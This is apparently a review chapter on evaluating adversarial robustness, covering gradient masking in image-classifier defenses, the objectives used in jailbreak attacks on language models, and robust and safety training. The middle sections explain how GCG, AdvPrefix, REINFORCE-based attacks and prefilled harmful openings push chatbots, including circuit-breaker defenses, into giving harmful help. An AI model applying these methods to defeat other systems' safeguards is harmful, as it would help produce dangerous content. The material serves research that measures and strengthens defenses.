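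Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using cross-entropy loss and the other DLR loss. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts against robust accuracy if any of the four attacks succeeds. Of 49 models from published defenses, all but one had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their developers had reported, and 13 were lower by more than 10 percentage points.

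### Three forms of gradient masking

A defense masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect, either because the defense includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or because of numerical problems.
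- **Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that randomly alter the image or the network, so that each calculation gives a different answer.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs many rounds of computation in sequence, which can shrink the slopes to almost nothing or make them enormous.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of each had claimed white-box robustness without offering a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defenses relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the limits each defense's developers had set. The other two used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the developers' claims about them.

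Against randomized defenses, the attack uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. One defense resized and padded each image at random. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called attacks over a larger set of random choices computationally "impossible". EOT reduced the defense's accuracy to zero.

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced a second kind of surrogate, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces part of the model instead of the attacker's goal. Suppose a defense rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. Pixel values of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 0.7, so the slope between them is zero. The attacker runs the real model, including the rounding, to get its output, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged, which gives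 that step a slope of 1. The resulting slopes are slightly wrong, but over many steps they still lead to adversarial examples. Using the smooth replacement to compute the output as well made the attack much weaker or useless.

One of the seven defenses, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone. The developers had trained the model against a weak attack, so it did not withstand a stronger one.

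### Gradients that are correct but misleading

Attacks can also fail when every gradient is accurate. The margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) showed that one of these two terms can dominate and send the attack the wrong way. In the paper's simplest example, the image is a single number at 0, and the attacker can move it up to 2 either way. If moving right lowers the correct logit at a rate of 3 and the wrong logit at a rate of 1, the margin loss rises at a rate of 2, so the attack moves right. But the correct logit soon levels off, and the label never changes. Moving left would have raised the wrong logit enough to flip the label.

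The attack by Ma and colleagues first optimizes one part of the loss, switching between the two parts at each restart, and then optimizes the full margin. Six of 17 defenses based on adversarial training had imbalanced gradients, and the attack lowered the robust accuracy of each of those six by over 2 percentage points more than the best single existing attack did. Ma and colleagues identified a major cause of the imbalance as label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to give the correct class a probability somewhat below 1.

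### Tests for masked gradients

Because masking can be accidental, evaluators look for results that would be impossible if the attack were working. A white-box attacker could ignore the gradients and run any black-box attack (one that uses only the model's outputs), so white-box attacks should never do worse. An attacker with no limit on the change could turn every image into the same gray square, so accuracy should fall to zero, apart from images classified correctly by chance. Athalye and colleagues listed five such warning signs. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, used a longer list, which also requires an attack's success to rise with the number of attack steps. They studied models trained with a method that limits the training gradients and adds noise to them to protect the privacy of the training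 data.

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran several of these tests on many models to measure how much each model masked its gradients, rather than sorting the models into two groups. The table gives an example failure for each of four tests.

| Test | Expected result | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | The attack succeeds more often | Against some privately trained models, PGD stopped improving after about 10 steps without reaching 100% success (Boenisch and colleagues) |
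| No limit on the change | Accuracy falls to 0% | A defense called adversarial interpolation kept 4% (Gomes) |
| Larger ε | Accuracy falls | For a model trained against FGSM, accuracy under FGSM rose from 77.0% to 88.5% when ε doubled (Gomes) |
| Black-box against white-box | The white-box attack does at least as well | For one defense, the best gradient-based attack left 32% and Square Attack left 20% (Croce and Hein) |

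The third model correctly labelled only 71% of unaltered images, so the attack actually improved its accuracy. PGD reduced that accuracy to zero.

Evaluators can also plot the loss along the direction of the gradient. Gomes found that for an undefended model, the loss rises quickly and stays high. For a robust model, it rises only a little, because the nearest adversarial example is farther away. For a model with masked gradients, it rises sharply near the image and then drops, so an attacker who follows the initial slope ends up at a point with lower loss.

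Ma and colleagues wrote that such tests cannot detect imbalanced gradients, but Gomes's results suggest that they catch some cases. Two of the defenses that Ma and colleagues found to be strongly imbalanced are adversarial interpolation, which failed the unlimited-attack test, and feature scattering, which passed it. But both were much less accurate under strong attacks than under weak ones. Adversarial interpolation's accuracy was 76% under FGSM and 39% under AutoAttack.

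### A defense that passes the checklist

Many developers began to treat the absence of all five warning signs of gradient obfuscation as proof that a defense was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add during adversarial training. Its developers had reported none of the five signs.

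On images from 100 classes, the same network without noise had a robust accuracy of 65.4% under PGD. One version of the noise defense raised this to 68.9%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 60.0%, so the noise had made the network less robust. With ε twice as large, the network without noise scored 50.9%, while the defended one scored 60.4% under ordinary PGD but only 42.6% with averaging. The noise had weakened ordinary PGD enough to look like a defense without triggering a warning sign. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding this averaging (EOT) to the checklist, but warn that it may still miss some cases. Athalye and colleagues had also said their list might be incomplete.

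Developers still make the inference that Popovic and colleagues warned against. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports success rates of 31.2–37.2% for gradient-based attacks and 18.7–31.5% for gradient-free attacks, and treats consistent results across attack types as a sign of genuine robustness. Those results rule out one symptom of gradient masking, in which gradient-free attacks succeed more often than gradient-based ones, but the noise defense didn't have that symptom either.

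### Adaptive attacks and the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense

Evaluators now rely mainly on adaptive attacks, which Athalye and colleagues define as attacks designed after the defense is complete, with full knowledge of how it works.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes an "anti-Goodhart" image classifier, designed to remain accurate when someone optimizes against it. The classifier makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise and small shifts, and feeds them all into one network. It then combines predictions from many of the network's layers, because an attack that fools the final layer often fails to fool earlier ones. The combining rule, CrossMax, first adjusts the scores so that no layer or class dominates. For each class, it then uses one of the higher scores, such as the third-highest, instead of the average,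 so that one badly fooled layer can't decide the outcome.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) and 48% on CIFAR-100 (100 classes). They measured these using AutoAttack with ε = 8/255, on models that had no adversarial training. They also showed that optimizing an image against a model produced recognizable features of the target class. Many robust models have this property, so it seemed to be evidence against gradient masking.

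Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found strong signs of gradient masking. A plot of the loss was full of spikes, which became much smaller when they averaged over the randomness. They also retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, a test that the original evaluation passed only 60% of the time.

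CrossMax was the main difficulty because the score it selects can come from a different layer at each step of the attack, which makes the gradient a poor guide to how the whole set of layers will respond. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, which made the model easier to attack, found adversarial examples for this version, and tested them on the original model. The table gives the accuracy after each addition to the attack, for models they trained with the released code.

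| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + examples from the model without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The results are for 100 test images, so each figure is uncertain by a few percentage points, but the fall from 62% to 11% is far larger. Every technique in the table already existed. The recognizable features were weak evidence of robustness, because a model can have them without being robust. Zhang and colleagues point out that this was also true of an earlier defense, ME-Net.

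The first version of the re-evaluation understated the defense's robust accuracy, reporting it as near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack had exceeded its own limit on how much it could change an image. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the change from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and published the corrected figures above. They now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

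Fort maintains that the defense has value. He attacked a larger version within the proper limit and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This is less than half of the original 48%, and a stronger attack might lower it further. He also argues that some successful attacks change what an image shows. When he gave a lecture audience a short list of classes, most people labelled an altered picture of a house as a road, as the model had. If such cases are common, robust accuracy counts some reasonable answers as errors, but Fort's evidence is two images and an informal vote.

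### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Adaptive attacks can support a defense as well as refute it. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes. One compression model resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and BPDA, a classic sign of gradient masking. Models that produced more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. At ε = 16/255, however, attacks using approximate gradients sometimes worked better than those using the true gradients, which suggests some masking when the changes are larger.

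*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defense against attackers who see only a model's output scores and have to estimate the gradient from repeated queries. The defense deliberately shifts that estimate in a consistent direction, which attackers can't average out as they can random noise. It held up better than two earlier defenses against the more successful of two adaptive attacks. Its protection depends on attackers not finding a way around the shift, since it works by misdirecting their search.

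The same weakness in testing has appeared in research on privacy. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct a model's training images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that developers had tested gradient-altering defenses only against fixed attacks and settings, and that simple adaptations to the attacks recovered substantially more private information. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, there is still no single testing method that covers all of deterministic models, randomized models, models that combine text and images, and AI agents.

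## Attacks on language models that aim for a fixed opening phrase

Attacks can measure the robustness of chatbots, as they do for image classifiers, and researchers read a low success rate as evidence of robustness. The rate can also be low because the attack optimized an objective that had little to do with getting harmful help. The choice of objective matters even more for chatbots than for image classifiers, because harmful help is harder to check for than a wrong label.

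### The ideal objective and its replacement

Let H be the set of all responses that would give harmful help with a request. An ideal attack would look for the prompt x that maximizes their total probability:

P(H | x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every response y in H

Nobody can list every response in H, and estimating the sum from samples takes a lot of compute. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common search method, typically compares 512 versions of a prompt at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 versions in all. Sampling 100 responses of 512 tokens for each version would mean generating about 13 billion tokens for a single request.

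Attackers therefore usually maximize the probability of a fixed opening, a, such as "Sure, here is", which the model can compute in one pass. This probability is related to the ideal objective as follows:

P(H | x) = P(a | x) × P(H | a, x) + [1 − P(a | x)] × P(H | not a, x)

The search raises only P(a | x) and ignores how often responses with or without that opening are harmful.

Suppose one prompt produces the opening 60% of the time, and 5% of the responses that start this way are harmful, along with 2% of all others. The total chance of a harmful response is 3.8%. A second prompt produces the opening only 10% of the time, but 70% of the responses that start this way are harmful, along with 30% of all others, for a total of 34%. The search would choose the first prompt, although the second is about nine times as likely to produce a harmful response.

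Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe a real case similar to the first prompt in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. An attack on Gemma 1.1 7B raised the probability of the target opening above 60%, but the model then completed its response harmlessly.

### How fixed-phrase attacks fail

Zhu and colleagues hand-labelled 800 attack responses from four models. On each model, attacks that aimed for the fixed phrase failed close to 90% of the time. The researchers sorted the failures into three types. In a direct refusal, the model declines from the start. An incomplete response begins agreeably and then stops or turns into a refusal. An unfaithful response answers a different, harmless question, for example by treating the request as a question about a video game.

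The table gives the results of their main experiment with the fixed phrase. GCG added 20 tokens to each request, and a judge model built for the study sorted the responses.

| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
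| Gemma-2 9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

Gemma-2 almost never refused, yet the attack succeeded on it least often.

As the search lowered the loss on Llama-3, incomplete and unfaithful responses replaced many of the refusals. Zhu and colleagues gave the search more freedom, first by letting it add 40 tokens instead of 20, and then by letting it write the whole prompt. The refusal rate fell from 46% to 37% and then to 16%, but the success rate was 13%, 16% and 14%. Incomplete and unfaithful responses together rose from 42% to 46% and then to 70%. Part of the last increase may have occurred because a prompt written from scratch need not contain the original request. On Llama-2, the same changes raised the success rate from 13% to 26% and then to 42%, so making the fixed phrase more likely does help against some models.

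To test whether a better search algorithm would succeed more often by lowering the loss further, Zhu and colleagues supplied the opening phrase as the start of the model's response. This sets the loss to zero, the best any search could achieve, but most responses still failed.

This check only approximates a perfect attack, because the rest of a response depends on the prompt as well as the opening. The approximation still seems reasonable, since across the four models and 50 requests, openings that more often led to harmful responses when supplied outright also tended to produce more successful attacks.

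### Misspecified and overconstrained objectives

An objective is misspecified if achieving it doesn't achieve the goal. It is overconstrained if it demands something the goal doesn't require, which makes the search harder. The fixed phrase has both faults. Incomplete and unfaithful responses are signs that it is misspecified, because the model began by agreeing and still gave no harmful help. Direct refusals can be a sign that it is overconstrained, because the search may have failed to elicit one particular wording when another would have been easier. They can also mean that the model is robust.

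When Zhu and colleagues dropped the word "Sure" from the target phrase for Llama-3, the search reached lower losses, but the success rate stayed the same or rose only slightly. The new phrase was easier to elicit, but the model still often followed it with something harmless.

The AdvPrefix method chooses openings separately for each model and request. It favors openings that usually lead to harmful responses, which addresses misspecification, and that the model is already fairly likely to produce, which addresses overconstraint. These two aims often conflict because longer openings tend to lead to harm more reliably but are harder to elicit.

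The success rates on Llama-3 depended on what the search could change:

| What the search could change | Fixed phrase | One chosen opening |
|---|---|---|
| 20 added tokens | 12.8% | 54.6% |
| 40 added tokens | 16.4% | 69.7% |
| The whole prompt | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| The whole prompt, with a different search method | 5.2% | 77.9% |

The best-known result, an increase from 14% to 80%, is in the third row and also appears in the version published at NeurIPS 2025. The gain was smaller in the more common setting where the attacker only adds text to the request, and on some other models. When the attacker could change the whole prompt, success rose from 47% to 59% on Llama-3.1 and from 7% to 51% on Gemma-2. More than a third of responses on both models were still unfaithful, so even a well-chosen opening is an imperfect stand-in for harmful help.

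Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to choose the openings and to score the final responses, which could have inflated the improvement. Three other judges gave similar final success rates for Llama-3 in the whole-prompt setting, between 82% and 84%, but their success rates for the fixed phrase varied more. The HarmBench judge gave the fixed phrase a success rate of 28%, twice the figure from Zhu and colleagues' own judge, so the improvement was threefold by its scores and nearly sixfold by theirs.

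### An objective based on the model's own responses

Geisler and colleagues replaced the opening with the expected harmfulness of the model's responses:

maximize E[R(y)], with y drawn from P(y | x)

Here R(y) is a judge model's score, between 0 and 1, for the response y. If R(y) equals the true probability that y is harmful, this average equals P(H | x), the ideal objective.

The difficulty is to find a slope, since the model generates separate tokens and the attacker cannot differentiate through the act of choosing them. REINFORCE, a method that Williams introduced for reinforcement learning in 1992, avoids the problem with an identity. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so

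∇ Σ P(y | x) R(y) = Σ P(y | x) R(y) ∇ log P(y | x)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so the attacker can estimate it from a sample. Each sampled response shifts the search toward prompts that make that response more likely, in proportion to how harmful it is.

Geisler and colleagues reduce noise by subtracting the average score of the other responses from each response's score. If three responses score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights become 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45. The search then looks for a prompt that makes the first response more likely and the other two less likely.

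The fixed-phrase objective is a special case. If the sample is always the fixed opening and its score is always 1, the right-hand side becomes ∇ log P(a | x), the slope that the older attacks follow. Geisler and colleagues therefore describe the fixed phrase as a biased estimator of expected harmfulness. It uses a response that the model might never give and scores it as harmful whatever comes next. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, proved more generally that raising the logarithm of expected harmfulness amounts to raising the likelihood of the model's own responses, weighted by how harmful they are.

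Geisler and colleagues call their objective asymptotically consistent, meaning that with an accurate judge and enough samples, a higher value corresponds to a higher chance that the model gives harmful help. The fixed-phrase objective lacks this property, so an attack can optimize it perfectly and still fail.

In practice, their attack uses at most four responses per step, and at the start nearly all of the model's responses are harmless. The search therefore normally includes the fixed phrase among its responses as a starting hint, so it still depends on the old surrogate early on but can move away from it later. In one attack on Llama 3, the fixed phrase became more likely during the first steps, then less likely once the model's most probable response was harmful. Some successful responses began with a refusal and then gave the answer, which the fixed-phrase objective does not encourage.

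Geisler and colleagues tested both objectives on 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests with its own judges. They used two search methods, GCG and a version of PGD adapted to text.

| Model | GCG, fixed phrase | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, fixed phrase | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
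| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

GCG's success rate on Llama 3 roughly doubled. PGD's rose much less, but it had already been higher than GCG's with the fixed phrase. On Llama 2, PGD gained little under either objective, perhaps because the search was the obstacle.

For GCG on Llama 3, the objective mattered more than the gradient. When Geisler and colleagues changed prompts at random and used the new objective only to pick the best version, the attack still beat standard GCG by a wide margin. Adding one randomly sampled response to the fixed phrase raised the success rate only from 35% to 36%. Most of the gain came after they also included harmful responses the model had already given during the attack and the response it was currently most likely to give.

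### The result against circuit breakers

The largest relative change was against circuit breakers, a defense that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when harmful content begins to form. Geisler and colleagues report in their abstract that the new objective raised the success rate on a version of Llama 3 with this defense from 2% to 50%, but the two figures come from different sets of requests. On all 200 requests, the rate rose from 2% to 23%. The 50% figure covers only requests on which an attack had already succeeded against Llama 3 without the defense, and for these the search started from the harmful responses that model had given.

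The 23% figure is the fairer comparison with 2% because the smaller set excludes requests that Llama 3 could resist without any defense. But 50% is also informative because a real attacker could use a response from an undefended model in the same way. In a separate experiment with openings chosen by AdvPrefix, the success rate was 14% when the attack only tried to elicit those openings and 50% when it used them as a starting point for REINFORCE. Better openings helped against this defense, but scoring the model's actual responses helped much more.

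Geisler and colleagues note that the defended model often began to repeat itself late in its responses. A harmful response that becomes repetitive may be less useful to an attacker than one from the undefended model, even if a judge counts both as successes.

### How a weak surrogate makes a model look safer

Testing the circuit-breaker defense only with the fixed phrase would suggest that it stops 98% of attacks. The later test used the same model weights and changed only the attacker's objective. Geisler and colleagues warn that when researchers treat low success under the fixed phrase as a measure of robustness, "the true robustness might be grossly overestimated". Gradient masking led to a similar mistake with image classifiers, where attacks failed although adversarial examples existed. But an attack on a language model can fail even when the gradients are accurate and the search works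 perfectly, because the objective was poorly chosen.

A weak surrogate can also rank models' robustness incorrectly. In Zhu and colleagues' test with 20 added tokens, the fixed phrase made Gemma-2 look like the most robust of the four models, with an attack success rate of 11%. With one chosen opening, its rate was 42%, and Llama-2 had the lowest at 24%. The fixed phrase had hidden the difference between a model that usually refuses and one that usually gives off-topic answers. In Geisler and colleagues' tests with GCG, the success rates for Llama 2 and Llama 3 differed by only 3 percentage points with the fixed phrase, but by 17 with the new objective.

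The problem could grow as developers respond to known attacks. Geisler and colleagues expect developers to focus on preventing the kind of response that the fixed phrase targets, because so many attacks use it. Developers can train a model on examples that begin with the familiar opening and then refuse, but Zhu and colleagues conclude from their results that this training does not generalize to new openings. A model trained this way would score better against the standard attack without becoming equally robust to others.

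### What the new objective inherits from its judge

Expected harmfulness equals the ideal objective only if the judge's scores are accurate probabilities. Geisler and colleagues found that the judges they used gave nearly every response a score close to 0 or 1. Human raters disagree about many responses, so scores this extreme are unlikely to be well calibrated for responses between refusal and real harm.

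A search that maximizes a judge's score will also find responses that the judge wrongly counts as harmful. For the GCG results, the same HarmBench judge supplied the score during the attack and decided at the end whether the attack had succeeded, so an error that helped the search would also have raised the reported success rate. The same judge wrongly counted the gardening joke in Zhu and colleagues' study as unsafe.

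In the PGD experiments, a smaller judge guided the search and a larger one scored the final responses. Success still rose by 30 percentage points on Gemma 1.1 7B, so the gains are less likely to have come from the quirks of a single judge. But both judges come from HarmBench and may share some errors. Geisler and colleagues also printed randomly chosen examples of successful attacks and saw no systematic problem in them, though a few examples can't establish an error rate.

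The final score covers only the response the model gives when it always chooses the most probable next token. That response also guides the search, so the test somewhat favors the attack. A prompt that makes this response harmful may not make the model's other responses harmful, so the reported rate isn't a direct estimate of P(H | x). During the search, the judge evaluates at most the first 128 tokens of a response, while the final score covers up to 512.

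Success rates are hard to compare between studies because the requests and judges differ. Using GCG with the fixed phrase and 20 added tokens, Zhu and colleagues measured a 13% success rate on Llama-3 8B, while Geisler and colleagues measured 35%. Zhu and colleagues ran the search for twice as many steps, which should, if anything, have raised their rate. An overly lenient judge makes a model look less safe and a weak attack objective makes it look safer, so the two errors can partly cancel and produce a plausible success rate.

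More recent attacks also depend on the quality of a judge. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed phrase with a harmfulness score for the whole response, which can distinguish a cautious answer from a harmful one. The score comes from a small model trained to predict the average rating of three larger models, so it can inherit any mistake those models share.

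## Defenses trained on a stand-in for robustness

A defender who trains a model to withstand attacks has to produce those attacks during training, so the training attack becomes part of the surrogate. Researchers write adversarial training for image classifiers as a min-max problem:

min_θ Σ_i max_δ ℓ(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i), with no pixel changed by more than ε

Here f_θ is the classifier with weights θ, x_i is a training image, y_i is its correct label and δ is the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change can cause.

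In practice, developers train on the change that an attack such as FGSM or PGD finds, which may not be the worst one. Adversarial training therefore minimizes only a lower bound on the inner maximum (the highest loss that any allowed change can cause), and that bound can fall while the maximum rises.

Suppose an image is a single number that the attacker can change by up to 1. In one network, the loss rises steadily from 0.2 at the original image to 0.7 at the limit. In another, it rises to 3.0 halfway and falls to 0.1 at the limit. FGSM takes one full step to the limit, so it finds losses of 0.7 and 0.1. Training against FGSM therefore favors the second network, although its worst-case loss is 3.0, more than four times the first network's.

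### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD would find the peak in that example, but a seven-step PGD attack needs about seven times as many gradient computations as FGSM. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tested whether FGSM is good enough for training. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested them against a strong PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

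| Attack used in training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of ε | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 1.25ε | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 2ε | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 70.9% | 40.4% |
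| PGD with 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. The model overfits to the attack used in training, and its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. In ordinary overfitting, a model still does well on its training data but does badly on new data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) recorded a training run in which accuracy under PGD collapsed around epoch 13 (the thirteenth pass through the data). Accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped at the same time, so a developer who tested only against FGSM would have seen an improvement.

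In the two settings that failed, every pixel with a nonzero slope moves exactly to its limit, whether by a step of ε from the original image or a step of 2ε from any permitted starting point. The network is therefore never trained on smaller changes. With a random start and a step of 1.25ε, about three-eighths of the pixels stop short of the limit. Wong and colleagues suggest that training examples need to cover the whole range of permitted changes.

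With their remedy, FGSM training was useful again and took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD training with the same speed-ups. They describe the two as equally effective, but in this comparison PGD training was still 4.6 percentage points more robust. The other remedy, early stopping, checks accuracy under PGD on a small batch during training and stops training when that accuracy collapses. This uses a stronger attack as the metric without running it at every training step.

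Changing the training method may only delay the collapse. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports that it occurred at around epoch 30 with plain FGSM training and around epoch 180 with a variant called FAST-FGSM.

One explanation is that FGSM finds the worst change only if the loss is close to a straight line near the image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, therefore added a penalty, GradAlign, on curvature:

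Ω = 1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))

The two gradients are taken at the image x and at a randomly shifted copy, x + η. If they point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the penalty is zero. *SORA* (2026) gives the recommended weight on this penalty as 0.2. GradAlign prevented the collapse and let FGSM training work at larger values of ε, but it made training about three times slower, which cancels much of the time FGSM saves.

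Curvature explains why FGSM stops working but not why the network becomes curved so abruptly. *ZeroGrad* (2021) attributes the change to tiny, fragile input gradients, while *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) triggered it by adding features to images that predict the label but are easy for an attacker to alter. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network loses almost all the features shared between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the change to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to recognize a hidden trigger. These accounts could describe different parts of one process, and researchers have not settled on a single cause.

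### Certified training and why tighter bounds can do worse

Certified training replaces the lower bound with an upper bound. For each image, the developer computes a number U that is at least as high as the loss under any permitted change, and trains the network to minimize the sum of these numbers:

min_θ Σ_i U_θ(x_i, y_i), where U_θ(x_i, y_i) ≥ max_δ ℓ(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

If U is low enough, the developer has proved that no permitted change can alter the label. The surrogate can no longer overstate the classifier's robustness to these changes, but it can greatly understate it.

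The simplest bound, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a lower and upper limit on each neuron's value and passes these ranges from layer to layer. Suppose two neurons both copy a pixel whose value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but IBP treats the two ranges as unrelated and gives −0.2 to 0.2. Tighter methods, called convex relaxations, keep track of how neurons depend on the same input and would give 0.

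In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović and colleagues (2021) compared several relaxations as training objectives and found that none of the tighter ones consistently beat interval bound propagation (IBP). This is surprising because a tighter bound is closer to the real worst case and so should be a better surrogate. IBP is also poor at certifying networks trained without a defense.

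Their explanation is that some bounds are harder for gradient descent to lower than others. Some tight relaxations produce a loss that jumps. DeepPoly, for example, has to place a straight line below the ReLU function, which turns negative inputs into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. It uses either a flat line or a sloping one, whichever fits more closely. If the neuron's input ranges from −1.01 to 1, it uses the flat line and the neuron's lower bound is 0. If the range is −1 to 1.01, it uses the sloping line and the lower bound is −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore change the bound abruptly, and the gradient does not reflect the jump. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) lists two further causes that earlier work identified, a lack of smoothness and a high sensitivity to small changes in the weights.

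Later methods avoided the problem in two ways. According to the same paper, the leading methods deliberately shrink the IBP ranges until they are no longer true bounds. This makes the network more accurate but gives up the guarantee during training, so the developer needs a separate, sound method to certify the result. Gaussian loss smoothing instead keeps the tight relaxation and averages the loss over small random changes, which smooths out the jumps. Its success supports Jovanović and colleagues' explanation, since the tight bounds became useful once gradient descent could optimize them.

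### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Training a language model against one attack can also fail to protect it from others. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested R2D2, a version of Mistral 7B trained against the GCG attack. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of harmful requests, but prompts written by another language model succeeded on 68.7%, and supplying the first words of the answer succeeded on 46.9%.

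Most safety training doesn't use an attack at all. Developers show the model harmful requests and raise the probability of refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that this mainly changes how a response begins. The probability of a harmful response h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

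Suppose a model produces the first token of a response, h₁, with probability 0.5, and the rest of the response, given h₁, with probability 0.8. Training that only cuts the probability of h₁ to 0.0001 reduces the probability of the full response from 0.4 to 0.00008. The model looks safe, but an attacker who supplies h₁ still gets the rest with probability 0.8.

To see whether real models are like this, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between models with and without safety training at each token of a harmful answer. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. They also found that Llama-2 7B without safety training answered 68.6% of 330 harmful requests harmfully. Starting each response with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut this to 2.1%, achieving most of what safety training is meant to achieve.

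Standard training does little to discourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't start an answer with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the reward applies to the model's own responses, and once these nearly always begin with a refusal, the model is rarely penalized for what it would write after a harmful beginning.

Qi and colleagues added examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal r follows. Their loss is

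α × E[−log P(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + (1 − α) × E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

The second part preserves the model's usual answers y′ to ordinary requests x′. The value of α was 0.2. The value of k was 0 in half of the safety examples and a random number from 1 to 100 in the rest. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-2 7B Chat.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
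| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, requests from AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Attack success fell most for the attack that most resembles the new training examples. It also fell for GCG, which is better evidence of general robustness, but nearly one GCG attempt in five still worked. General usefulness fell slightly, with the model's win rate against an older model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

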